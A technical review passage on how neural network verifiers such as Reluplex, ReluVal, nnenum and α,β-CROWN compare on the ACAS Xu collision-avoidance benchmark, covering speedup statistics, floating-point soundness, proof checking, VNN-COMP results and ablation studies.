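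Eight cores can make a program at most about 8 times faster, and 16 cores at most about 16 times. The real gain was probably smaller. Some of ReluVal's threads sat idle while others finished, and Bak and colleagues found that running two threads per core helped nnenum much less than adding physical cores.

The table shows ReluVal's speedup over Reluplex divided by these upper limits. All figures except the claimed average are calculated from the 15 published times.

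| Measure | Speedup | Divided by 8 | Divided by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claimed in the paper | 200 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Mean of the 15 ratios | 2,313 | 289 | 145 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 120 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Median ratio | 107 | 13 | 6.7 |
| Ratio of total times | 8.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

If the claimed 200-fold speedup is right, extra cores account for a factor of at most 8 to 16, and the algorithm accounts for the remaining 12.5 to 25. If the speedup is measured by total time instead, the extra cores could account for all of it. Dividing the speedup on each property by 16 still leaves ReluVal faster on 11 of the 15 properties, but slower on properties 2, 3, 7 and 9.

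Wang and colleagues have a reasonable defence. They present easy parallelization as an advantage of their method over solvers like Reluplex, and someone with an 8-core computer does get the answer sooner. This argument is strong for property 9, which involves a single network, but weaker for properties 1 to 4, which involve dozens. There, the same person could keep all the cores busy by running eight copies of Reluplex at once, each on a different network.

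Running copies side by side can also slow each one down. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* describes tests with Gurobi on a 20-core machine. Each property took much longer on average with 16 runs at a time than with four, although each run had only one thread. Eight copies of Reluplex might therefore be less than eight times as fast as one.

### What an average can hide

A mean speedup gives every instance equal weight, even when one instance takes up nearly all of the time. If a new verifier cuts the time for one instance from 10 seconds to 1, and for another from 1,000 seconds to 500, the speedups are 10 and 2, so the mean is 6. But the total time falls by only about half, from 1,010 seconds to 501.

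An arithmetic mean of time ratios can make each of two tools look faster than the other. If tool A takes 10 seconds on one instance and 1 second on another, and tool B takes 1 second and 10 seconds, the ratio of A's time to B's averages 5.05, and so does the ratio of B's time to A's. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios, is 1 in both cases. However, it gives a cut from 10 seconds to 1 second on an easy instance the same weight as a cut from 10 hours to 1 hour on a hard one.

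In the ReluVal comparison, property 12 contributes 71% of the sum of the ratios. It involves one network, but it has the same weight in the average as property 1, which involves 45.

The choice of properties also has a large effect on the measured speedup. ReluVal cut the total time by a factor of 6.4 on the ten original properties and by a factor of 286 on the five that Wang and colleagues added. They may have had good reasons for choosing those five, but including them makes the average much higher.

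When one solver times out, the calculated speedup depends on the time limit. ReluVal proved property 13 in 148 seconds, and Reluplex was still running after 48 hours, which gives a speedup of more than 1,166. With a one-hour limit, the same comparison would have given a speedup of more than 24.

Timeouts can also make a new tool look worse than it is. The total of 443,561 seconds for Reluplex on property 1 is only 12% higher than the time Katz and colleagues needed for the 41 networks they solved. If Reluplex was 12 to 24% slower in the rerun on this property too, the total includes almost no time for the other four networks. In that case, ReluVal's real speedup on property 1 was well above the reported factor of 30.

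The mean speedup can be higher or lower than the speedup in total time, as happened with the two modes of NNV. In the test by Tran and colleagues, the exact mode had a mean speedup of 19 over Reluplex, but the total time for the 17 instances fell only by a factor of 7.7, from 15,194 seconds to 1,970. The over-approximate mode had a mean speedup of 118, while its total time was lower by a factor of 140. That mode took about six seconds on almost every instance, so it saved the most time on those where Reluplex was slowest.

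### Do the results hold up in other tests?

*Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* includes new tests of Reluplex and ReluVal on all 45 networks. The tests ran on a desktop computer, with eight processors for each parallel tool and a limit of five hours per instance. The paper reports times as totals in seconds.

| Property | Reluplex | ReluVal | Speedup | Speedup in the ReluVal paper |
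|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | >462,208 | 467 | >989 | >30 |
| 2 | >153,292 | 28,019 | >5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 28,454 | 759 | 37 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 11,880 | 56 | 212 | 31 |

ReluVal was much faster here than in its own paper, taking 467 seconds on property 1 instead of 14,603. Its times for properties 1, 3 and 4 are close to the 459, 601 and 55 seconds that Wang and colleagues reported for Neurify, so the public version of ReluVal may have included Neurify's sloping lines by then. Wang and colleagues had already combined the two for their tests on handwritten digits.

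These results support the claim that the new method was much faster, but they may come from a different program than the one in the original paper. The total time excluding property 2 fell by a factor of at least 392, or at least 49 after dividing by eight to account for the eight cores.

The same paper lists 7,457 seconds for NNV's exact mode on property 3, whereas Tran and colleagues had listed 1,371 seconds in their 2020 paper, with the same model of processor. The face-lattice method took 511 seconds, so its speedup over NNV is 15 or 2.7, depending on which NNV time one uses. Tran and colleagues had reduced the number of linear programs in the 2020 version of NNV, so the slower time may come from an older version.

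The code for both papers comes from the same group, so the papers are not fully independent. Their times for Reluplex and undivided Marabou on properties 3 and 4 are identical, and probably come from one set of runs.

### Settings, versions and tuning

The face-lattice tests used default settings for ReluVal and for Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode. According to the paper, the best settings differ between networks, so the defaults may not show either tool at its best. ReluVal, for example, has one mode that searches quickly for counterexamples but can miss them, and a slower mode that doesn't. Another setting controls how many splits it makes before it starts looking for counterexamples.

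Bak and colleagues took more care with the tools they compared with nnenum. They ran Marabou with 12 workers and the options its developers had recommended, and ERAN with the options its developers had given them. Two of NNV's developers were coauthors, so a badly configured run of NNV is less likely. nnenum was also at a disadvantage because it used the free linear solver GLPK, while some of the other tools used Gurobi, which is probably faster.

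Bak and colleagues developed nnenum's optimizations on the same 180 instances that they then used for the comparison. Simple contraction, for example, became part of the final version because it beat the exact method on these instances. They acknowledge the risk of overfitting: the program may suit this benchmark better than other problems. They argue that the instances are varied and resemble other control networks, and that their measurements already took more than five days. A separate set of test networks would have been a better safeguard.

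According to the NeuralSAT paper, α,β-CROWN's developers tuned an average of ten parameters for each benchmark. Tuning helps anyone checking these particular networks, but it makes the result a poorer guide to how the program would perform on new ones.

The version of a program can matter more than the choice of rival. The NeuralSAT comparison includes Marabou's entries from the 2021 and 2022 competitions. On the same machine with the same time limit, the 2021 version proved 138 ACAS Xu instances and the 2022 version proved 97, so a paper that tested only the newer version would have made Marabou look much weaker.

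### A GPU verifier and CPU verifiers on one machine

For the NeuralSAT comparison, each verifier used the installation scripts that its own developers had prepared for the competition. The experimenters ran every instance three times and took the median result. These are the numbers of ACAS Xu instances solved within 15 minutes each:

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
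| nnenum | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 46 | 185 |
| Marabou, 2021 version | 138 | 46 | 184 |
| NeuralSAT | 137 | 47 | 184 |
| MN-BaB | 105 | 47 | 152 |
| Marabou, 2022 version | 97 | 45 | 142 |

Only α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB used the GPU to compute bounds on these networks. nnenum, which uses only CPUs, solved one more instance than α,β-CROWN. This doesn't show which program was faster, because an answer after one second counts as much as an answer after 14 minutes. The processor also had 64 cores, far more than most of the CPU verifiers had in earlier tests.

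Measuring a GPU's contribution requires running the same algorithm with and without it. *Fast and Complete* (2020) did this on image classifiers with a forerunner of α,β-CROWN. The program ran much faster on one CPU core and a GPU than on eight CPU cores, especially for the wider and deeper networks.

Even when the program bounded only one region at a time on the GPU, it was about 2 to 10 times as fast as BaBSR, a branch-and-bound verifier that computes its bounds with the linear solver Gurobi. Some of the speedup therefore probably came from replacing the linear solver with bound propagation. The gap may be smaller on ACAS Xu, where the networks are tiny and many searches end before they have enough regions to fill a GPU.

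### Do the answers carry the same guarantee?

A speed comparison is also unfair if one program does less to ensure its answers are right. Reluplex uses double precision, but its checks for rounding errors don't guarantee soundness. ReluVal uses less precise 32-bit numbers but rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up (outward rounding).

Wang and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without outward rounding. A neuron's value lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002, and the program keeps only seven decimal places. Ordinary rounding turns both bounds into 0. If the next layer multiplies the value by 1,000, the computed range is still 0 to 0, although the true range is 0.00001 to 0.00002. Outward rounding gives a range of 0 to 0.0000001 before the multiplication and 0 to 0.0001 after it. Both ranges are wider than necessary, but they contain the true values.

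Wang and colleagues had found false counterexamples in Reluplex's results, and the face-lattice paper describes another, for property 2. This property requires that clear of conflict not have the highest score. For the input Reluplex reported, clear of conflict had the lowest score, −0.00, and the other four advisories scored between 0.18 and 0.30, so the input did not violate the property.

A false UNSAT answer is more dangerous than a false SAT answer because it comes with no input to test. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that false UNSAT answers occur. They developed an efficient way to find violations in a trained network for inputs on which a complete verifier had declared it robust.

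Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic would not remove the problem completely, because the network itself runs in floating-point arithmetic in use. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) discusses two reasons why its outputs can differ from the mathematical ones: the number of digits the computer keeps and the order in which it does the calculations. In double precision, for example, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two computers that add up a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore get different scores.

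*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes avoiding this problem for ACAS Xu by adding a layer that rounds each of the five inputs to a limited set of values, so that a program can run the network on every combination. With 20 values per input, that would take 3.2 million runs. If these runs use the same software and hardware as the aircraft, the result accounts for all rounding errors in the network's arithmetic. However, it applies only to the network with the added layer, so it doesn't settle the standard instances.

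Some verifiers would be slower if they guarded against rounding errors. Bak and colleagues say they ignored these errors mainly because they had no fast linear solver that rounded outward. Exact arithmetic would increase solve times at least tenfold, which is more than the difference between many of the competing tools.

There is little sign that current verifiers give wrong answers on the standard instances. Bak and colleagues found no disagreements among the tools they tested, and the NeuralSAT comparison found no wrong answers. Agreement between several programs is good evidence that their answers are correct, although they could all make the same mistake on an instance with a very narrow margin.

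### The cost of a checkable proof

Marabou's checkable proofs offer a stronger guarantee for UNSAT answers. But its built-in checker also uses floating-point arithmetic (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025), so rounding errors could affect the check too.

*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) introduced a proof checker written in Imandra, a language in which programmers can also prove that their programs are correct. On proofs for ACAS Xu instances, it took about twice as long as Marabou's own checker when it skipped the lemmas, which are the steps that derive new bounds from the ReLUs. It took about 150 times as long when it included them.

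Checking a proof can take much longer than solving the query. In the tests for *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024), Marabou solved its queries and produced the proofs in about 0.92 seconds, while formal checking took about 106 seconds on average.

The proofs can also become very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the size of a Marabou proof depends heavily on the number of splits, and that storing a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network. To produce a proof, a GPU verifier that examines millions of regions would have to record why it discarded each one.

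*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tested ways to shrink these proofs and allowed five hours per ACAS Xu query on a single processor, about 155 times the competition's limit of 116 seconds. The two limits serve different purposes, but they show that the fastest published times are for answers without checkable proofs.

### The speedup that remains

Two single-threaded tests give the strongest evidence of a large overall gain. Reluplex took 518,030 seconds to solve 161 instances of properties 1 to 4. Five years later, Kern and colleagues' DPNeurifyFV solved 178 instances of the same four properties in 52.7 seconds, which is about 10,000 times as fast. Adding 60 seconds for each of the two instances it left unfinished, and nothing for Reluplex's four timeouts, reduces the factor to about 3,000. If the newer computer was three times as fast, a factor of about 1,000 remains.

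Wang et al., Tran et al. and Bak et al. were right that the newer methods were much faster than Reluplex, even where their averages exaggerated the difference. The published comparisons are less reliable for ranking the newer tools, because differences of 2 to 10 times between them are no larger than the effects of using extra cores, testing an older version of a tool or reporting an average that favours easy instances.

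## What happens when the tools run under common rules?

In the annual competition, VNN-COMP, the organizers run every verifier themselves on rented cloud machines of equal price. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances in 2025 and three did in 2026, but only α,β-CROWN did in both years. Because so many tools score at or near the maximum, the results depend on a handful of instances, and PyRAT missed a perfect score in 2025 by just one.

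### From private machines to rented ones

In 2020 each team ran its own program on its own hardware, and nnenum was the only one to settle every ACAS Xu instance. The organizers introduced common file formats and common hardware in 2021. In 2022 they added a standard format for counterexamples and made the whole test automatic, as Kaulen and colleagues recount. Each team now submits scripts that install and start its program, and the organizers run them on Amazon's cloud. In 2025 and 2026, teams could choose between three machines:

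| Machine | Virtual CPUs | Memory (GB) | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 | none |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 | A10G, 24 GB |
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 | V100, 16 GB |

Nobody chose the p3 machine in either year.

The earlier results that Zhou and colleagues cite left little room for improvement. In 2021 nnenum proved every UNSAT instance, and in 2024 NeuralSAT proved all but one and CORA all but five.

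### Points, penalties and overhead

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether SAT or UNSAT, and loses 150 for a wrong one. Timeouts and "unknown" earn zero. The tool with the most points on a benchmark gets a score of 100 for it, and the others get scores in proportion to their points.

The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that answered SAT has to supply a counterexample, and the organizers run the network on it. Because of rounding errors, some counterexamples in 2025 violated a property on one machine but not on another, so the organizers published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one with a tolerance of 10^-6. The ACAS Xu results were the same in both.

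The rule changed again in 2026 because, as Ladner and colleagues explain, a tolerance can make a true property look false, so two tools with opposite answers could both be right. A counterexample must now lie exactly within the input box. If its output falls short of a violation by no more than 10^-4, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against tools that answered UNSAT.

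The organizers adjust each tool's time limit for its start-up overhead. They estimate this overhead as the tool's shortest time in tests that include tiny networks. The adjustment matters for comparing algorithms, but a user who checks a single property still has to wait for the program to start. On most of the easy SAT instances in 2025, α,β-CROWN took about 6.4 seconds, of which 6.0 were overhead, and nnenum took about 1.1 seconds, of which 0.9 were overhead. Someone who checks thousands of properties in one session might wait for start-up only once, and the organizers are considering a mode that processes instances in batches.

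Earlier competitions also gave a bonus for speed. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition had no such bonus, and the 2026 competition didn't either. An answer after one second now earns as much as one just before the time limit. On ACAS Xu, a bonus would often have depended on differences of a second or less.

### The 2025 results

Seven tools took part in 2025, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Marabou was not among them.

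| Tool | Machine | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total | Wrong | Overhead (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 64 CPUs | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 | 0.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 32 CPUs, GPU | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 | 5.9 |
| α,β-CROWN | 32 CPUs, GPU | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 | 6.0 |
| PyRAT | 64 CPUs | 139 | 46 | 185 | 0 | 6.0 |
| CORA | 32 CPUs, GPU | 137 | 46 | 183 | 0 | 10.9 |
| SobolBox | 64 CPUs | 118 | 43 | 161 | 1 | 2.7 |
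| NNV | 32 CPUs, GPU | 71 | 39 | 110 | 0 | 14.2 |

The three tools with perfect scores differed widely in solve time. On property 2 with N1,5, nnenum found a counterexample in 1.2 seconds, α,β-CROWN in 6.6 and NeuralSAT in 114. PyRAT found none and so missed a perfect score. (The published list numbers the instances without naming them, so the networks and properties here and below are identified by their order.) On property 2 with N3,3, NeuralSAT needed 92 seconds and PyRAT 110. With a limit of 60 seconds plus overhead, NeuralSAT would have failed to solve at least three instances, and PyRAT at least two more than it did.

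Even nnenum took about 62 seconds to prove property 1 on N2,9 and on N5,8, compared with one to three seconds on most other networks. It seems to have spent the extra minute on a first attempt that reached a fixed time limit before it tried something else.

SobolBox searches for violations without proving that none exist. It runs the network on a large number of well-spread sample points, improves the most extreme ones by local optimization, and answers UNSAT if none of the outputs it has computed comes close enough to a violation. Its developer, Sarthak Das, calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still counted 118 of them as proofs, since an UNSAT answer stands unless another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox took about 0.2 seconds per network on property 1, excluding start-up time, so a speed bonus would have rewarded it for unproven answers.

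The organizers eventually want to require proofs for UNSAT answers, which would close this gap. Results from Marabou suggest that producing and checking such proofs would add a lot of time.

### The 2026 results

In 2026 the field grew to 13 tools. The ACAS Xu instances and the time limit stayed the same.

| Tool | GPU machine | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total | Wrong | Overhead (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
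| α,β-CROWN | yes | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 | 5.6 |
| PyRAT | yes | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Vibecheck | yes | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 | 1.7 |
| CORA | yes | 137 | 47 | 184 | 0 | 1.0 |
| NeuralSAT | yes | 139 | 44 | 183 | 0 | 3.2 |
| nnenum | no | 139 | 44 | 183 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Bright | yes | 133 | 46 | 179 | 0 | 2.9 |
| ACT | yes | 132 | 46 | 178 | 3 | 10.9 |
| NNV | yes | 130 | 47 | 177 | 0 | 8.2 |
| SobolBox | no | 115 | 42 | 157 | 0 | 7.4 |
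| n2v | yes | 80 | 38 | 118 | 0 | 4.1 |
| SuperSimple | no | 54 | 38 | 92 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Agate | yes | 85 | 0 | 85 | 46 | 2.7 |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who also develop nnenum, built the new verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Vibecheck combines most of the methods described so far, including zonotopes, star sets, adjustable slopes and branch and bound on a GPU, and it came second overall. Agate's 46 wrong answers came from a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

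Some tools again had trouble with property 2 on N1,5. NeuralSAT didn't solve it this time, and nnenum's answer was the one the organizers counted as wrong. Katz and colleagues did not include this pair in their original set. Without it, four tools instead of three would have had a perfect score in 2025.

Property 7, on which Reluplex timed out, is no longer hard for the leading tools. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.4 seconds, Vibecheck in 1.5 and PyRAT in 1.8, not counting overhead. NeuralSAT and nnenum failed to find one within the time limit, although both had found one in 2025.

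The published times for single instances also give a rough idea of each tool's typical and worst performance. In the medians below, unsolved instances count as slower than all solved ones. Times are in seconds.

| Tool | Median | Slowest solved instance |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 0.25 | 77.5 |
| PyRAT | 1.2 | 25.4 |
| CORA | 2.1 | 67.0 |
| Vibecheck | 3.2 | 18.1 |
| NeuralSAT | 11.5 | 43.0 |

α,β-CROWN took between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds on the SAT instances and less than 2.5 seconds on most proofs. Property 2 on N3,3 took it 12.9 seconds. These times must exclude start-up, since the program needs 5.6 seconds just to start.

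The tool nnenum, which ran without a GPU, had the lowest median solve time but also the slowest solved instance in the table. Which tool is fastest therefore depends on whether a user has many easy properties or a few hard ones.

NeuralSAT's median shows a limit of the overhead correction. Almost all of its proofs took between 11 and 14 seconds, however easy or hard they were for other tools. It probably spends a fixed amount of time on another step first, such as searching for counterexamples. If one of the organizers' tiny test networks has an obvious counterexample, NeuralSAT would skip most of that step on that network, and the measured overhead would not include the time it normally takes. SobolBox changed even more between the two years. In 2026 it took 65 to 69 seconds on nearly every instance it declared UNSAT.

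### Equal cost, unequal machines

The g5 and m5 machines rent for the same price, but the g5 has half as many virtual CPUs, so it benefits a program only if its GPU makes up for the difference. NNV's developers chose the g5, but they say that only one of NNV's methods uses the GPU, and that method gives probabilistic guarantees instead of proofs. NNV's star-set analysis runs entirely on CPUs and might have been faster on the m5.

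PyRAT provides the best evidence of how much the choice of machine matters, because its team switched from the m5 to the g5 in 2026. The table compares its times on four proofs with those of two tools that kept the same type of machine. Times are in seconds, and the 2025 figures exclude each tool's overhead.

| Tool | Year | Property 1, N1,1 | Property 1, N4,9 | Property 2, N3,3 | Property 2, N4,2 |
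|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT, without GPU | 2025 | 7.2 | 70 | 104 | 51 |
| PyRAT, with GPU | 2026 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 13 | 25 |
| nnenum | 2025 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| nnenum | 2026 | 1.0 | 39 | 67 | 68 |
| NeuralSAT | 2025 | 12 | 15 | 86 | 15 |
| NeuralSAT | 2026 | 11 | 14 | 43 | 14 |

PyRAT became about 33 times as fast on N4,9 but only twice as fast on N4,2. Its software also changed, so the GPU may not account for all of the speedup. Switching to a GPU may also have weakened PyRAT's guarantee. In 2025 its team described its calculations as safe against rounding errors, but in 2026 they claimed this only for runs on a CPU.

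By contrast, nnenum became up to 16 times slower on these four proofs. A different student had taken over development, and the new version had better support for image networks. It still proved all 139 UNSAT instances, so the slowdown doesn't show up in the number of proofs.

NeuralSAT's results suggest how much a result can vary by chance. The two competition reports list the same version of the program and the same type of machine, yet from 2025 to 2026 its time on N3,3 halved and it found three fewer counterexamples. On property 2 with N1,6, it found a counterexample after about 60 seconds in 2025 and after 0.6 seconds in 2026. If the listing is correct, this is probably because the search for counterexamples depends on random choices. A difference of two or three instances between tools is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

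### Tuning to a known test

Teams must fix their settings before the organizers publish the final test sets. The organizers draw new instances for some benchmarks each year. One of these benchmarks, about predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts, had 62 instances in both 2025 and 2026, but 23 were SAT in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

The 186 ACAS Xu instances never change, so this precaution has no effect on them. A team can run its program on all of them in advance and keep whichever settings work best. The α,β-CROWN settings that MathWorks reproduces were written for this one benchmark, and NNV's developers also say that they adapt their approach to each benchmark. A perfect score by a tuned tool shows that these properties can be settled quickly, but it is weaker evidence of how the tool would do on a different collision-avoidance network.

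Both competition reports mention less tuning and benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year as ideas for the future. ACAS Xu can no longer track progress well, because a tool that solves every instance cannot improve its score.

### How easy has the benchmark become?

Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a deliberately minimal baseline for the 2026 competition. It first looks for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN on the whole input box, without splitting anything. If neither proves the property, it gives up.

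SuperSimple settled 92 of the 186 instances, 54 as UNSAT and 38 as SAT, so almost half of the benchmark needs no branch and bound. All 54 proofs are for properties 3 and 4, whose input boxes are small. It did not prove property 1 on any of the 45 networks, although the margin there is very wide, because even good linear bounds are too loose over such a large box without splitting.

Seven of the 13 tools scored between 95 and 100 on ACAS Xu in 2026. The overall ranking adds up the scores from 24 benchmarks, so ACAS Xu separated these seven tools by less than five points out of 2,400. MathWorks also uses the benchmark as teaching material in *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, which takes users of its software through all of the competition's properties.

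For most of the field, the benchmark now tests for bugs more than for speed. NeuralSAT and nnenum both solved 183 instances, but nnenum's one wrong answer reduced its score from 98.4 to 90.3.

### Making the old instances harder

ReluSplitter makes stable neurons unstable without changing the network's function, so each instance keeps the same correct answer but takes more work to verify.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose the input z of a neuron lies between 1 and 5 over the whole box. The neuron is active everywhere, so it outputs z and causes no relaxation error. But z can also be written as

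z = max(0, z − 3) − max(0, 3 − z) + 3

For z = 4 this gives 1 − 0 + 3 = 4, and for z = 2 it gives 0 − 1 + 3 = 2. One stable neuron has become two unstable ones, because z − 3 and 3 − z both range from −2 to 2. Applying another ReLU to the result keeps the function the same outside the box too, where z may be negative.

A verifier that relaxes the two neurons separately no longer gets the exact value. With Neurify's parallel lines, for example, the output can be anything from z − 1 to z + 1. Later layers then start from wider ranges, so more of their neurons may look unstable. Exact enumeration also does extra work, since it has to split the set at z = 3 even though the network follows the same linear formula on both sides.

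The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark contains both original and modified instances, and the modified ones have three times the time limit. Besides ACAS Xu, it draws on three sets of image classifiers. It was an optional extra in 2025 and part of the main competition in 2026. These are the numbers of instances solved, with a dash where the results list no entry:

| Tool | 2025, of 220 | 2026, of 120 |
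|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 171 | 120 |
| Vibecheck | – | 120 |
| NeuralSAT | – | 108 |
| ACT | – | 108 |
| PyRAT | 77 | 94 |
| Bright | – | 82 |
| NNV | 4 | 57 |
| SuperSimple | – | 52 |
| n2v | – | 33 |
| nnenum | 24 | – |
| CORA | 6 | – |

In 2025 the tools' scores differed far more on this benchmark than on the ordinary ACAS Xu instances. nnenum had a perfect score on the ordinary instances but solved only 11% of the benchmark, while α,β-CROWN solved 78%. Part of this gap comes from the image classifiers, which suit nnenum less well. The published totals combine all four sources, so they don't show how much harder the ACAS Xu instances became.

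In 2026, two tools solved all 120 instances. The set was smaller and contained different instances, so the result doesn't necessarily mean α,β-CROWN had improved. SuperSimple solved 52 of the instances without splitting, which suggests many were still easy.

The 2026 competition also included two new sets of 50 instances with ACAS Xu networks. They use a new version of the specification format that can describe properties involving several networks, or several runs of one network. One set is called "monotonic", presumably because it asks whether an output always rises or falls with an input. All 50 instances are SAT, and four of the five tools with results solved every one. The other set, called "isomorphic", was harder:

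| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 38 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 32 |

All four tools had solved at least 184 of the 186 standard instances, but the leading verifiers can still perform differently on the ACAS Xu networks when the properties are new.

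## Which ideas produced the speedups?

In experiments that changed one part of a verifier at a time, tighter bounds and better choices of where to split gave the largest gains on ACAS Xu. Both help even on a single core. Splitting inputs instead of neurons made little difference by itself, although several of the fastest tools do it. Quick searches for counterexamples can speed up only the SAT instances, which make up 47 of the 186 in the competition set. The only evidence about GPUs on these networks comes from comparing whole programs.

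### Reluplex as branch and bound

Rudy Bunel and colleagues made the main controlled comparison in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* and extended it in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. They point out that Reluplex has all the parts of a branch-and-bound program. It branches by splitting a ReLU, bounds the output with linear constraints, and searches for a counterexample through its repairs. Planet, a 2017 verifier by Rüdiger Ehlers, has a similar structure but adds the sloping upper line that Reluplex lacks.

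Seen this way, each part can be replaced separately. Bunel and colleagues wrote three new verifiers and compared them with the existing ones:

| Verifier | What it splits | How it chooses | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | neurons | no particular rule | built once |
| reluBaB | neurons | first unstable neuron in the earliest layer that has one | rebuilt after every split |
| BaB | inputs | widest range | rebuilt after every split |
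| BaBSB | inputs | quick estimate for each input | rebuilt after every split |

The program rebuilds the relaxation by solving linear programs to find each hidden neuron's new range, then redrawing the lines around its ReLU. This is slow, but the lines then fit the smaller region.

To choose which input to split, BaBSB halves each input's range in turn and computes a fast but rather loose lower bound on the margin for each half. It then splits the input whose worse half has the highest bound. For example, if halving the distance gives bounds of −4 and −1, and halving the angle gives −2 and −2, BaBSB splits the angle because its worse bound, −2, is higher than −4.

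The test covered 188 ACAS Xu problems, with one core and two hours for each. Reluplex solved 79.26% of them, or 149, more than any other existing method in the test. BaBSB solved 98.40%, or 185, within one hour, and it needed only about a hundredth of Reluplex's time to solve as many problems as Reluplex did. Bunel and colleagues show the other results as curves and describe the effect of each change in words:

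| Change | Verifiers compared | Effect on ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the relaxation | Planet and reluBaB | large |
| Split inputs instead of neurons | reluBaB and BaB | small |
| Estimate the effect of each split | BaB and BaBSB | large, with about a tenth as many regions |

The new verifiers were much slower per region. BaBSB took 1.81 seconds on average, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet. At these speeds, Planet could process almost five million regions in two hours and Reluplex 24,000, while BaBSB could process only about 2,000 in one hour. BaBSB still solved the most problems because it needed so few regions.

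Only the comparisons among reluBaB, BaB and BaBSB are well controlled, since all three are Python programs that use Gurobi. Planet and Reluplex are C++ programs that use GLPK, which is probably slower than Gurobi. Bunel and colleagues attribute the gap between Planet and reluBaB to the rebuilt relaxation, but reluBaB also tests random points for counterexamples and Planet doesn't. Planet solved none of the SAT problems, so some of the gap must come from the random testing.

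### How much do tighter bounds help?

A second experiment in the same paper is a cleaner test of bounds, because it leaves the search entirely to Gurobi. Each neuron gets an on/off variable δ, which is 1 if the neuron is active. If the neuron's input b lies between l and u, its output f must satisfy

- f ≤ uδ
- f ≤ b − l(1 − δ)

Gurobi discards cases by first solving an easier problem in which δ can be a fraction, and how well this works depends on how tight the bounds l and u are. Bunel and colleagues tried computing these bounds with interval arithmetic and with Planet's relaxation. On ACAS Xu, the version with interval arithmetic was much slower.

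Replacing both u and −l by the larger of the two made Gurobi slower again, because the easier problem then allows outputs further from the true ones. For example, if a neuron's input b ranges from −1 to 9, its true output at b = 0 is 0. The easier problem allows the output f to rise to 0.9 (at δ = 0.1) with the original constants, and to 4.5 (at δ = 0.5) when both constants are 9.

The very large constants that Katz and colleagues used therefore probably slowed Gurobi down. But even with better constants from Planet's bounds, Gurobi solved fewer of the 188 problems in two hours than Reluplex did.

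Tests of later tools on ACAS Xu also found large gains from tighter bounds, although the size of the gain varies with the starting point. Symbolic intervals saved far more time in ReluVal than its other techniques, and the additional variables for unstable neurons had the largest effect in DPNeurifyFV.

### The price of a tight bound

A tighter bound can make a verifier slower if it takes too long to compute. Changliu Liu and colleagues measured this computing time in their survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, after rewriting many published methods in the programming language Julia. They computed the range of every neuron in two networks, each with ten hidden layers of 20 neurons. One network has a single input and random weights, and the other reads 784-pixel images of handwritten digits.

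The table lists the methods roughly from loosest to tightest, with times in milliseconds. The zonotopes and the fast bound, which BaBSB also uses for its estimates, gave identical ranges.

| Method | 1 input | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| ReluVal's symbolic intervals | 0.2 | 135 |
| Neurify's sloping lines | 24 | 64,000 |
| Zonotopes | 0.06 | 8.7 |
| Fast bound | 0.25 | 1.1 |
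| Linear programs | 2,300 | 30,100 |
| Linear programs, starting from zonotopes | 1,500 | 22,200 |

Linear programs gave the tightest ranges but took about 40,000 times as long as zonotopes on the small network. Zonotopes gave tighter ranges in less time than the methods from ReluVal and Neurify. Liu and colleagues warn that Neurify's 64 seconds may be due to their own implementation of it, and that two networks are too few for general conclusions.

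The last two rows also show the effect of running fast checks before slow ones. Starting from the zonotope ranges did not seem to change the final result, but it cut the time by 35% on the small network and 26% on the large one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the linear programs were easier to solve because the zonotopes had already shown some neurons to be stable.

In nnenum, a similar zonotope check cut the time by almost a third on one ACAS Xu instance and saved no time on another. Quick checks have therefore saved a modest amount of time when a program still had to do the slow calculation for many neurons.

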